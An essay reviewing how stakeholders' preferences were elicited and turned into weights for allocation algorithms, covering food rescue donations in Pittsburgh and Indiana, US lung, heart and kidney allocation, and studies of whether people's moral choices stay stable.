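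Later studies of the same data disagree somewhat about how much the division of votes could have mattered. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found that the participants differed mostly in how strong their preferences were, and less in what they preferred. The Borda rule ignores how strong preferences are, so moving votes between groups would change few recommendations.

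In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) gave 19 participants equal votes and used five aggregation methods, including Borda, to rank simulated batches of ten recipients. Under each method, the participant whose own ranking least matched the collective one agreed with it on a little under 60% of pairs. Baharav and colleagues count this as a success, because their measure of proportionality entitles one person in 19 to only about 5%. But a random ranking would match on 50% of pairs, so that participant gained little from having a vote. When they kept only the two features that divided participants most, the lowest agreement under Borda fell to about 9%. Lee and colleagues don't report rerunning the charity's past donations with equal votes, which would show directly how many donations would have gone to different recipients.

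Lee and colleagues also think it is virtually impossible to gain by giving false answers, because each model is used in many decisions that nobody can foresee. This seems too confident. Two participants worked at pantries in areas with very different poverty rates, 5% and 53%. The first pantry would gain in most decisions if poverty counted for less, and the second if it counted for more, so either employee could gain from false answers without foreseeing any particular donation. With three votes each, they couldn't have gained much, and nothing suggests that either tried.

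### A test on 1,760 past donations

To see what the algorithm would do, the researchers ran it on 1,760 donations that the charity had placed between March and August 2018, when it had 380 eligible recipients. They compared its choices with the dispatchers' real ones:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
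| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate of recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income of recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |

The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations to 100 if one recipient gets them all. The half of the recipients that got the fewest donations received about 5% of the total under the dispatchers and about 20% under the algorithm. The algorithm also sent somewhat more food to areas where fresh food was hard to buy.

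The charity had feared that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives, but the drives got shorter. The dispatchers' uneven distribution had not been necessary to keep trips short, so the algorithm could improve both. The test therefore provides little evidence about the trade-off the participants had spent a year considering. At some point, sending more food to poor areas must require extra miles of driving, and the test doesn't show how many.

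It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the participants' weights. Lee and colleagues tested a program that chose recipients at random, and it reached a Gini index of 32, so donations can be spread evenly without using anyone's values. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because neither the dispatchers nor the random program favoured them. But all the participants wanted poorer areas to have priority, so a model of any one of them might have produced a similar shift. The researchers didn't test an algorithm built from the three staff members' models alone, so we can't tell whether asking 23 people is better than asking three. Nor did they test one with weights they had chosen themselves. The test does show that the participants' algorithm would have done better than hurried dispatchers.

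A project in Indiana dealt with a similar problem without eliciting anyone's weights. Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *Automating Food Drop*, worked with a charity that finds food banks for truckloads of food that shops have rejected. There too, a few recipients got most of the donations. Psomas had been one of the WeBuildAI researchers, but this time he and his colleagues chose a rule based on theorems and simulations. The software finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, then picks whichever has received less food per person served.

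Under this rule, no driver travels more than three times *L*, the length of the best route that passes a food bank. The food bank nearest the start is at most *L* away. From there, the driver could return to the start and then go to the destination, and each of those legs is at most *L*. The same argument works in reverse for the food bank nearest the destination. Mertzanidis and colleagues proved that no rule with a better guarantee for drivers can also guarantee reasonable fairness. In simulations for Indiana, drivers travelled on average only 12% further than their best route, and the amount of food per person soon became almost equal.

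So a charity can correct a skewed distribution without asking its stakeholders for weights. The Indiana rule still contains a value judgement, because it aims for equal food per food-insecure person and gives no extra priority to the poorest areas. Mertzanidis and colleagues made that judgement on behalf of the people affected. It may be uncontroversial enough for rejected truckloads, but a rule that only equalises food per person leaves out several other factors that the Pittsburgh participants wanted to count.

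The Pittsburgh simulation also simplified the dispatcher's job. It excluded recipients that couldn't take the type of food or would close too soon, but Lee and colleagues don't mention accounting for recipients that turn down a donation. On the Indiana platform, food banks can refuse a load, and the software hands the case to a human after the fifth refusal. Refusals would lengthen some drives and might shift donations back towards the organisations that always accept them.

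### Gaining trust and losing it

All the participants said that being consulted made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight came to see the charity more favourably or with more sympathy, in some cases because they learned how hard it was to choose between recipients. Four felt more motivated to work with it.

This evidence has weaknesses. The participants had volunteered, nobody interviewed a comparison group that had only been told about the algorithm, and the people who built the algorithm did the interviewing. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. A charity with hundreds of volunteers couldn't win them over through that kind of personal contact.

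One volunteer trusted the charity less after taking part. She cared most about food access, income and poverty. When the researchers showed her graphs of each group's average weights, she saw that the staff gave these features little weight, and concluded that the staff believed in different principles from hers. She had also put a lot of effort into her own model, and couldn't tell whether the other participants had been as careful. She still called the algorithm fair, because everyone had helped to make it, and she hoped that the staff would reconsider once they saw how their views differed from other people's.

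Her reaction is a drawback of openness, but not obviously a failure. She had learned something true about the people who run the charity, and if the researchers had hidden the graphs, her trust would have rested on a mistake. The staff also learned from the graphs that some volunteers gave recipients' needs as much weight as short drives. They had assumed that volunteers would care most about short drives, and one staff member wondered whether she had been hearing only from volunteers who complained. The staff also discovered that some of them had been favouring mid-sized organisations and others large ones.

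### The people who eat the food

The participants did not represent the full range of people the charity affects. All but one were white. Of the 16 who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree, and their average household income was $65,700. Lee and colleagues say this reflects who volunteers and works for charities in Pittsburgh, and they planned to recruit more people from minorities next time. Driving for the charity takes a car and free time, which many people who need donated food don't have.

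The people who eat the food had no representatives of their own among the participants. Lee and colleagues give three reasons. Recipient organisations don't usually tell their clients where the food came from, so the clients know little about how the service runs. The charity had no contact details for the clients, for privacy reasons. Employees of the recipient organisations, who know the clients, could speak for them.

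The lack of contact details made it hard to include clients, though pantries could have passed on an invitation. The argument that clients knew too little is weaker. They may not know how dispatchers work, but they can still say whether a poor area far away should come before a richer one nearby. Donors knew little about what happened after a pickup, and they still got 11% of the votes. Having employees speak for clients is a form of what Baum calls measurement by proxy, and it has the usual problem that the proxy has interests of its own. A pantry's employee may want regular deliveries for her pantry, while a client who uses several pantries may not care which of them gets the food. Clients had no votes, although the animal shelter had three.

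### What became of the system

The researchers built their tool into the customer database that the charity's staff already used, and it produced recommendations for a donation in about five seconds. They wrote that they would next deploy it, study its long-term effects and involve more people, including clients. There appears to be no public report that they did so, or that dispatchers ever used the tool to place real donations. Without one, people outside the project can't tell whether dispatchers would have followed the recommendations, or whether participants would still have thought the algorithm fair after it had been in use for a year.

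The charity has kept working with computer scientists, but on other problems. *RescueLens*, by Raman, Tang and colleagues, including two people from 412 Food Rescue, describes a tool the charity has used since May 2025. It uses a language model to sort volunteers' comments so staff can see which donors and recipients cause the most trouble. The charity has also grown. One organiser said it had become too hard to keep up with 800 recipients and 500 donors, about twice as many recipients as in the 2018 test. Shi, a computer scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, reports a randomised trial with Food Rescue Hero, a network of food rescue platforms that includes the charity. The algorithms in that trial concern when and how to contact volunteers, not who gets the food.

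The data have been used for longer than the tool. Besides the two studies from 2026, *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) reused the models of 18 stakeholders to test a method for inferring a decision-maker's principles from past choices. Ariel Procaccia, one of the WeBuildAI researchers, was still teaching the case to Harvard students in spring 2026, in a lecture called *Social Choice and AI*.

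## Whose preferences decide who gets a donated organ?

Since March 2023, the United States has ranked patients waiting for a donated lung using weights based partly on a survey. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules for allocating organs from people who have died. Its committee for each organ proposes policies, and its Board of Directors votes on them. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) oversees the network.

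### From boundaries to points

American organ policies traditionally sort patients into classes. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Concept Paper* (2023) describes the heart system, which classifies patients by medical urgency, age group, blood type and distance from the donor, then ranks them within each class by waiting time. Because the classes have strict boundaries, a patient one mile outside a distance limit can rank behind someone inside it who is less sick.

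Continuous distribution replaces the classes with a single number, the composite allocation score. Each patient gets a rating between 0 and 1 on each attribute, such as urgency or distance, and the score is the weighted sum of these ratings, as in the pantry formula. The patient with the highest score is offered the organ first. Clinical data can determine much of each rating, but not the weights.

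Before choosing new weights, the network wanted to know which ones its old lung policy implied. Stewart (2021) describes the analysis, which used rank-ordered logistic regression to find the weights that best reproduce the order in which the old policy ranked patients. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports implied weights of 81% for being close to the donor and 7% for urgency.

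The 81% comes from an extreme comparison, between a patient at the donor's hospital and one 4,415 nautical miles away. If the points fell evenly with distance, 500 miles would be worth about 9 points out of 100. That is still more than the 7 points for urgency, and Alcorn confirms that distance remained the largest factor over more realistic ranges.

### Importance on a scale from 1 to 9

To collect opinions on new weights, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare attributes instead of patients. For each pair, they say which attribute matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

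Suppose a nurse compares urgency, survival after the transplant, and closeness to the donor. She rates urgency 3 against survival, survival 3 against closeness, and urgency 3 against closeness. Each answer goes into a table along with its reverse, so if urgency is 3 against survival, survival is 1/3 against urgency. Multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root and scaling the results to add up to 100% gives the weights:

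| | Urgency | Survival | Closeness | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.08 | 58% |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 28% |
| Closeness | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.48 | 14% |

(Saaty's own procedure uses matrix algebra, but with three attributes it gives the same weights.)

The nurse's answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency counts three times as much as survival, and survival three times as much as closeness, urgency should count nine times as much as closeness. If she had answered 9 for that comparison, closeness would have had a weight of 8% instead of 14%. The method accepts inconsistent answers and calculates compromise weights, which is useful when participants are tired, but one hasty answer can nearly double a weight.

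A more serious problem is that the exercise asks people to compare factors without specifying their ranges. OPTN's explanation gives the example of whether blood type or distance is more important, all else being equal. A nurse thinking of 50 miles and a surgeon thinking of 2,000 may answer differently even if they agree about every patient. Swing weighting avoids this problem.

### Who answered

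Alcorn reports that 196 people took part in the lung exercise in 2020. Excluding those who came back to finish later, they spent an average of eight minutes on it. The exercise had 16 questions, one for each of the 15 possible pairs of six attributes and one comparing two kinds of efficiency, so participants spent about half a minute per question on average.

According to minutes published by OPTN (2020), staff of transplant hospitals made up 44% of the participants and patients 31%. The rest were mostly from other parts of the transplant world, with only 5% classed as "general public/other". Of the 57 people counted as patients, two thirds had already had a transplant or were related to someone who had. Another 17%, about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of the patients came from around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged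 them to take part.

The groups had different priorities, which their jobs may partly explain. Hospital staff were the only group to put medical urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and find recipients for them, cared more than any other group about efficient placement. These staff also ranked people who had once donated an organ highest, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. According to the minutes, this may be because the staff work with kidneys, where such donors already get priority.

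OPTN published one set of results that counted every participant equally and another that counted each of the six groups equally. In the second, about eight laboratory professionals had as much influence as about 86 hospital staff. OPTN's staff told the committee that informed participation mattered more than a very large sample, and Alcorn warned its members not to treat the exercise as an opinion poll. That's fair, but ten participants on or near the waiting list is still a small number.

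### Who decided

The answers could "help inform" the weights, according to the minutes of the next meeting (OPTN, 2020), but they were not binding. The lung committee had done the same exercise, and its members now compared their own answers with everyone else's, discussed the differences and prepared to do it again. Staff planned to ask members to argue for the view they disagreed with. Members could also enter their own weights into a tool and see how patients' positions on the list changed. Boston's parents never had a similar opportunity. The next step was to choose several sets of weights to simulate, before the committee wrote a proposal and the Board voted.

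The weights moved as follows. The community column counts the six groups equally, and the last two columns come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*:

| Attribute | Old policy, inferred | Committee's early answers | Community's answers | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after a transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
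| Under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Past organ donor | – | 9% | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Efficient placement | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

A sixth attribute, candidate biology, gives points to people who are hard to match because of their blood type, antibodies or height. The community gave it 18%, compared with 15% in the original score.

The balance between urgency and survival after the transplant, the first two rows, is the clearest sign that the consultation may have mattered. The old lung score counted urgency twice as much as survival, and the committee's early answers favoured urgency even more, at about three to one. The community weighted the two almost equally, and so did the final score. This doesn't prove that the community changed the committee's mind, because the committee also had simulations to consider.

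One participant objected to having to choose between the two attributes, writing that what mattered was the difference between a patient's chances with a transplant and without one. Giving the attributes equal weight comes close to ranking patients by that difference. Suppose urgency is 1 minus the chance of surviving without a transplant, and the other attribute is the chance of surviving with one. Their sum is 1 plus the difference, so the patient who would gain most comes first. The match is only approximate in the real score, which uses survival over one year without a transplant and over five years with one.

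The five years are also a change from the exercise, which asked about survival for one year after the transplant. Some participants commented that a year was too short, and at least one person at the committee's meeting suspected that others had been thinking of longer survival anyway. The 25% therefore applies to something slightly different from what the community weighed.

### The Board changes a weight

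The community, the committee and the original score all gave efficient placement a weight of about 10%. In November 2025 the Board raised it to 15%, against the committee's advice.

HRSA had found that organ procurement organisations were skipping patients at the top of the lung list more often since the new score came in. About 15% of lungs in 2024 went to someone out of sequence. The lung committee's meeting minutes (OPTN, 2025) suggest that slow offers are the reason. A hospital has an hour to respond to the first offer and then half an hour for each patient, so working through the top 20 places could take at least 11 hours. When the list is long and spread over many hospitals, staff may give up on it and find someone who will take the lung quickly.

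This is a good argument for changing the weight, because if staff ignore the list, their preferences decide who gets that lung instead of the community's. HRSA's representative also told the committee that the network now faced legal claims, which were using up money meant for patients.

The committee was not persuaded that the weight was the cause. Skipping had already declined for two months without any change to the score, and members wanted another three to six months of data. In simulations of a 15% weight combined with a new scale for distance, the median distance fell by about 100 nautical miles, and the number of hospitals among the top 25 places fell from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Children and short patients, who already find it harder to get a lung, might do slightly worse.

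According to the minutes, members voted 12 to 0 to leave the weight unchanged. The vice chair then asked which change they would choose if the Board insisted on one. Nine chose the 15% option and three abstained. Three days later, the Board voted 30 to 2 to adopt 15% as an emergency measure, and cut every other weight in proportion (OPTN, 2025).

Five points can easily change who gets a lung. Suppose one patient lives far from the donor and has 50 of the 90 points for everything except efficiency, plus 2 of the 10 efficiency points. A second lives nearby and has 43 and 8. Under the original weights the distant patient wins by 52 to 51. After the change, her 50 points shrink to 47.2 and her efficiency points grow to 3, which makes 50.2. The nearby patient gets 40.6 plus 12, or 52.6, and wins. (The new distance scale would alter these figures further.)

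The new weights took effect in May 2026, before the public could comment. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, complains in *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) that the Board skipped the usual consultation and overruled the experts, and it warns of more deaths on the waiting list. The simulations don't clearly show more deaths, but they don't show that the change is safe either. A representative of the registry that analyses transplant data told the committee that counting deaths might miss the harm, because patients who wait longer can be much sicker by the time they have surgery.

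Many people objected before comments closed on 3 July 2026. The foundation had supplied a template letter, so the number of comments is a poor guide to how many people had thought about the weights. In one of the more useful comments, LifeLink of Georgia, an organ procurement organisation, accepted that the Board has the final say but asked it to explain why it had departed from the committee's advice. The emergency measure lapses after 12 months unless the Board adopts it permanently.

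The 32 Board members replaced a weight of 10% that 196 people had helped inform. The Board is responsible for the whole system, and the 2020 exercise did not cover how much efficiency should count if staff were skipping the list. But the Board could have asked the same people that question in a consultation of only eight minutes each.

### Hearts and kidneys

Lungs were the first organ to move to continuous distribution, and the projects for other organs have stalled. The kidney project ran its own hierarchy exercise in early 2022, with 431 participants according to OPTN (2022), and was still producing updates in winter 2025. The heart committee began its project in August 2022. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024) reports the results of a "values prioritization exercise" that ran from January to March 2024.

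In July 2025 HRSA told the network to pause this work. Heart committee members feared for the safety of adults and children waiting for hearts and agreed to send the Board a letter of concern (OPTN, 2025). By September the reason given for the pause was the need to deal with skipped patients first, and the committee's chair expected it to last for months, perhaps up to a year (OPTN, 2025). In October 2026, more than a year after the pause began, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, by Itai Zilberstein and colleagues, still described continuous distribution as only "under consideration" for hearts. There appears to be no announcement that the kidney project has resumed.

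### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Kidneys also come from living donors, and researchers have used survey responses directly in an algorithm for matching these donors with patients, though only in simulation. A patient may have a relative who is willing to donate but whose kidney isn't compatible. In a kidney exchange, two or more such pairs swap donors. Software searches all the pairs for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants.

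Often several sets of swaps are equally large. Suppose Ann's pair could swap with Ben's or with Carl's, but not both. Either swap gives two transplants, so the software must choose between Ben and Carl some other way. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman and colleagues (2020) used the public's judgements to break such ties. Das groups their work with WeBuildAI as a promising way to turn people's judgements into an algorithm's objective.

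Freedman and colleagues recruited members of the public through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They first asked participants which characteristics of a patient should count, and took three from the answers: age, drinking habits before the illness, and general health. They then described eight imaginary patients, each of whom was 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. A second group of participants compared these patients in pairs, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a weight for each patient. The young, healthy, light drinker ranked first, and the old, heavy drinker with a history of cancer ranked last.

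The algorithm maximised the number of transplants and used the weights only to choose between options that gave the same number. In simulations, the patients whom participants favoured still received kidneys more often than under an algorithm that ignored the three characteristics, and those they disfavoured received them less often. The exact weights mattered little as long as their order stayed the same. In Ann's case, for example, Ben gets the kidney whether his weight is twice Carl's or ten times as high.

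This use of public opinion is modest, which makes it safer. Choices about drinking are hard to interpret, because a pairwise comparison doesn't show the participant's reason. She may think that a heavy drinker would benefit less from the kidney, which is a medical prediction that doctors could make better. Or she may think that he deserves it less, which is closer to the judgements of social worth that discredited Seattle's dialysis committee. Researchers have since used similar kidney cases to test whether people give the same answer twice.

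### Asking what the whole system should achieve

Both the lung exercise and the kidney survey used decision-level questions, which are about the rule for making each decision, in this case how to rank patients. Zilberstein and colleagues think such questions confuse means with ends. A person may want the available hearts to provide as many years of life as possible, but have no idea whether that requires giving urgency more weight or less. Outcome-level questions are about the results people want, and a computer then finds the rule.

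Their participants compared two imaginary versions of the US heart system, each described by six figures. In one of the questions, the options were roughly as follows:

| Result | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Patients surviving a year on the waiting list without a transplant | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Patients getting a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% |
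| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 854 | 805 |

The screen also showed the rates as numbers of people. Option B meant 692 fewer deaths a year, but 55 fewer transplants for people from poor areas. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

The software chose each question based on the participant's earlier answers. For up to 30 questions, it narrowed down the possible combinations of six weights, much like the halving method for the food charity's driver. It then switched to a slower method that eliminates the remaining candidates and is mathematically guaranteed to get close to the participant's weights. The guarantee assumes that she has stable linear weights and answers without mistakes, though the method also tolerated errors fairly well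 in simulations.

Twenty-six people finished, after about 40 questions each on average. The quickest needed 17 and the slowest 74. Others gave up after about eight questions, and the researchers left them out. Averaging the weights of those who finished, which is only one way of combining them, gave:

| Goal | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
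| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Overall transplant rate | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Rate for hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Rate for patients from poor areas | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Shorter distance | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Some of the standard deviations, which measure how much participants differed, are at least as large as the averages. The average for hard-to-match patients is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, which suggests that a few participants cared a great deal about these patients and most hardly cared at all.

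Each participant then answered ten more questions to test the weights. Participants' weights predicted 75.8% of their answers exactly, or 80% excluding the cases they found too close to call. Counting near misses as correct raises the figure above 90%. The weights predict answers well above chance, but not nearly well enough to be treated as a full account of what participants want.

Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether a language model could predict participants' choices better than the linear weights. They gave the models thirteen participants' written explanations of some of their choices, along with their earlier answers. The linear weights predicted 82.3% of this group's check answers (107 of 130), and the best language model set-up predicted 79.2% (103 of 130). The difference is too small to say with confidence that either method is more accurate. Even if the two are equally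 accurate, the linear formula is preferable because an optimiser can use it directly and a participant can inspect it.

### Ninety-five per cent of whose ideal?

The researchers then trained a neural network to allocate hearts in a way that scores well under the average weights. They compared it with three other policies in a simulation based on real patients and donors from April to December 2019. The first was the current US policy. The second, called greedy, gave each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life. The third made optimal allocations using advance information about which hearts and patients would arrive, so its score is the best achievable.

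| | Current policy | Greedy | New policy | Perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Overall transplant rate | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate, patients from poor areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
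| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of best score | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The policy using elicited weights gets 95%, against 66% in the headline comparison, but the greedy policy gets 92% without eliciting any preferences. Most of the improvement therefore comes from pursuing years of life, which a designer could have guessed people want. The elicited weights add at most three percentage points. That gain still matters, because it includes a transplant rate for patients from poor areas that is more than five percentage points higher than under the greedy policy.

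The score also rates every policy using the participants' own weights. The new policy was trained on those weights, but the officials who wrote the current policy never saw them. Someone who cared only about survival on the waiting list would see almost no difference, since the current policy achieves 87.3% and the perfect planner 87.6%. Someone who cared only about distance would prefer the current policy, which moves each heart 121 fewer miles.

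The new policy does better than the current one on five of the six goals, all except distance. If only years of life and distance are counted, with life scored from 0 (no years) to 1 (12 years) and distance from 0 (1,000 miles) to 1 (0 miles), the current policy gets 0.38 for life and 0.39 for distance, and the new one gets 0.84 and 0.27. The current policy then comes out ahead only if distance has more than about 79% of the weight. Few people would defend that for hearts, so the new policy's lead doesn't depend on the exact weights, although the size of the lead does.

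The percentages depend on where the scales start. If the zero points moved so that every policy gained 0.5, the participants' preferences and the order of the policies would stay the same, but the current policy would have 84% of the best score instead of 66%, and the new policy 97% instead of 95%. The participants therefore did not say that the current policy is two thirds as good as the best one.

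The researchers recruited the 26 participants by circulating the survey in academic communities. They note that this is comparable to the number of large US heart transplant centres, but that doesn't make the participants similar to those centres' doctors, let alone their patients. People waiting for a heart might give survival on the waiting list a weight far above 0.28. It would be well worth surveying them, and the same software could be used to do it.

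The researchers chose the list of goals before the survey began, drawing on clinical experts and earlier research, so adding participants wouldn't change it. Some values are also hard to express as totals. Das notes that societies often give organs to the sickest patients even when treating healthier ones would save more life, because people find it harmful to live in a society that might abandon them. Someone who believes this has a view about the rule itself, which she can't express by responding to a table of results. A points system also lets a patient see why she ranks where she does, which is much harder with a neural network.

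The six goals also leave out children. In the lung exercise, priority for patients under 18 ranked first on average across the groups. Participants in the heart study could not ask for it, and a policy could reach 95% of the best score while giving children fewer hearts than they get today.

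## Do people give stable answers?

The lung score that took effect in 2023 drew on answers people gave in 2020, and it was still being used to rank patients in early 2026. Using survey answers this way assumes that people had a preference before they were asked and would give much the same answers later. In most surveys of this kind, each person answers only once, so nobody can check either assumption.

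### The same patients, ten times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give the same answer when asked the same question again. They asked people recruited online which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The first study recruited 30 people and the second 82, but many answered too few questions, so the results cover 19 and 52.

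Some of the repeated pairs were easy, and nearly everyone chose the same patient every time. Others divided people. In one pair from the second study, 53% of the choices went to patient A, who would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards.

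On the three contested pairs in that study, 12–14% of answers went against the person's own usual choice, compared with 1% or less on the easy pairs. In the first study, the figure was 10% on the only pair that truly divided people. The paper's summary gives a range of 10–18%, but the highest figure for any individual pair is 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people were consistent on all six pairs.

This measure makes people look steadier than they are. Someone who picks A 86% of the time, independently each time, will contradict herself 24% of the time if asked twice. But she is not guessing, since she goes against her usual choice only 14% of the time, while people who tossed a coin for each of 20 showings would go against theirs about 41% of the time.

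The best predictor of whether people changed their answers was how close the choice was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and used them to score both patients. The closer the scores, the more often the person changed her answer. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because on the pair described above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. Slips of the finger aren't a good explanation either, since people had to confirm each choice and went back in under 2% of cases. Nor is the number of differences between the patients, since one easy pair differed on all five features and 99% of answers to it were still consistent.

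This makes a weight hard to measure. A driver who prefers a pantry that is both nearer and poorer reveals nothing about *w*. Only her answers to pairs near her tipping point narrow it down, and those are the answers she is most likely to change a week later.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 74% for models of two different people. When the researchers repeated the procedure with simulated people who always followed one fixed rule, models of the same simulated person agreed on only about 88% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same real person would therefore appear even if that person always followed a fixed rule.

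### Wavering or changing their minds?

A person's answers may vary because she applies fixed weights inconsistently or because her weights change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations with a larger group. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. The sessions were about two days apart, and the patients had eight features. People changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

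People's preferences drifted a little over time. A person's models from two sessions agreed slightly less well when the sessions were a week apart than when they were two days apart, and the correlation between agreement and the time between sessions was −0.12. If people were only wavering, the time between sessions should have made no difference.

Keswani and colleagues then sorted people by how steady their answers were and how steady their fitted weights were:

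| Answers | Weights | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important features |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Did the same, from a more complicated start |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Used the most features, and kept changing their weights |

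The groups are split at the medians, so a person in a "less steady" group may still be fairly steady. People in the top two rows may have been learning which features mattered to them, or they may have tired after hundreds of comparisons and started ignoring some features. The shifting weights in the bottom row are weak evidence that people changed their minds, because the measure adds up the changes from session to session, so it can never fall and would rise even for someone who answered at random.

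The instability makes people harder to predict. Models trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the bottom group than for the top group. In three of four tests, the bottom group's error rate also rose with the number of questions answered since training. This rise is harder to explain by constant wavering, which should make a model equally inaccurate throughout.

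### Thinking aloud

Choices alone don't show why someone changed her answer. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public and had them explain their choices. Each person judged three pairs of patients, two of them from the contested pairs in the earlier study.

Four of the 20 participants changed their opinion about a feature while explaining it. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then started using them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some decisions, and several of these wanted more information. Missing information could make answers unstable even if the person's values don't change. Some participants cared about dependants only if they were young, so a person who pictures a toddler one day and a teenager the next may give the kidney to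 a different patient each time. A questionnaire could fix this by stating the children's ages.

Half the participants used thresholds or other rules that a linear formula can't express. One considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. People who use such rules can be consistent and still look inconsistent to an analyst, because a linear model will get different weights when fitted to different sets of pairs. But this can't explain why someone answers an identical question differently, since a fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same question.

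Asking people directly for their weights would not have solved the problem. Many said that weighing features best described what they did, but they could say only which features counted more, not by how much.

### When the next question depends on the last answer

Unstable answers do more damage when software uses them to choose the next question. The halving method can't recover from a slip or a change of mind. Suppose the driver's first answer puts *w* below 0.65, but she then remembers how many volunteers have quit over long drives and decides that it should be 0.75. She now favours the nearer pantry every time, so the estimate climbs towards 0.65 and stops there. Random questions would eventually include a pair with a tipping point of 0.7, and her answer would reveal that she had changed her mind.

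Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, identify three assumptions behind adaptive questioning: people's preferences are stable and unaffected by question order, the formula suits the way they think, and their answers are not too noisy. The researchers simulated violations of each assumption and tested two adaptive methods against random questions, using up to 50 comparisons.

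With five features, the better adaptive method usually recovered and overtook random questions after simulated people changed their weights partway through. With ten features and a late or drastic change, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. The advantage of adaptive questions also shrank when people used if–then rules, let one feature affect the weight of another, or relied on facts missing from the list of features, and it shrank more the further their reasoning was from the formula.

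The better adaptive method kept its lead even with a lot of noise if people had fixed weights and made errors only when comparing two options. It had almost no lead if people's weights varied from one question to the next.

These simulations show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In Johnston and colleagues' survey of real people, adaptive questions did better than random ones, but the survey took only a few minutes, so participants had little time to change their minds. A long survey with many features is riskier, and its designers would benefit from including some random questions and some repeated ones.

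### Choices with money at stake

Participants in the kidney studies were not affected by the result, and they might have answered more carefully, or just differently, if they had been. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment to test this with online workers who label data for machine learning, but reports no results.

Peng and colleagues planned an experiment to learn how to predict real choices from hypothetical ones, since a designer usually wants to know people's preferences before a system exists. In it, 1,000 workers would spend an hour transcribing handwriting and then vote on ways to divide a bonus, which could depend on how much they had transcribed and how well. Half would vote hypothetically. The other half would know that the researchers would carry out one of their votes, chosen at random, so nobody could gain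 by misreporting their preferences. Half of each group would also see information about the payouts under each scheme, such as the lowest, highest and average amounts.

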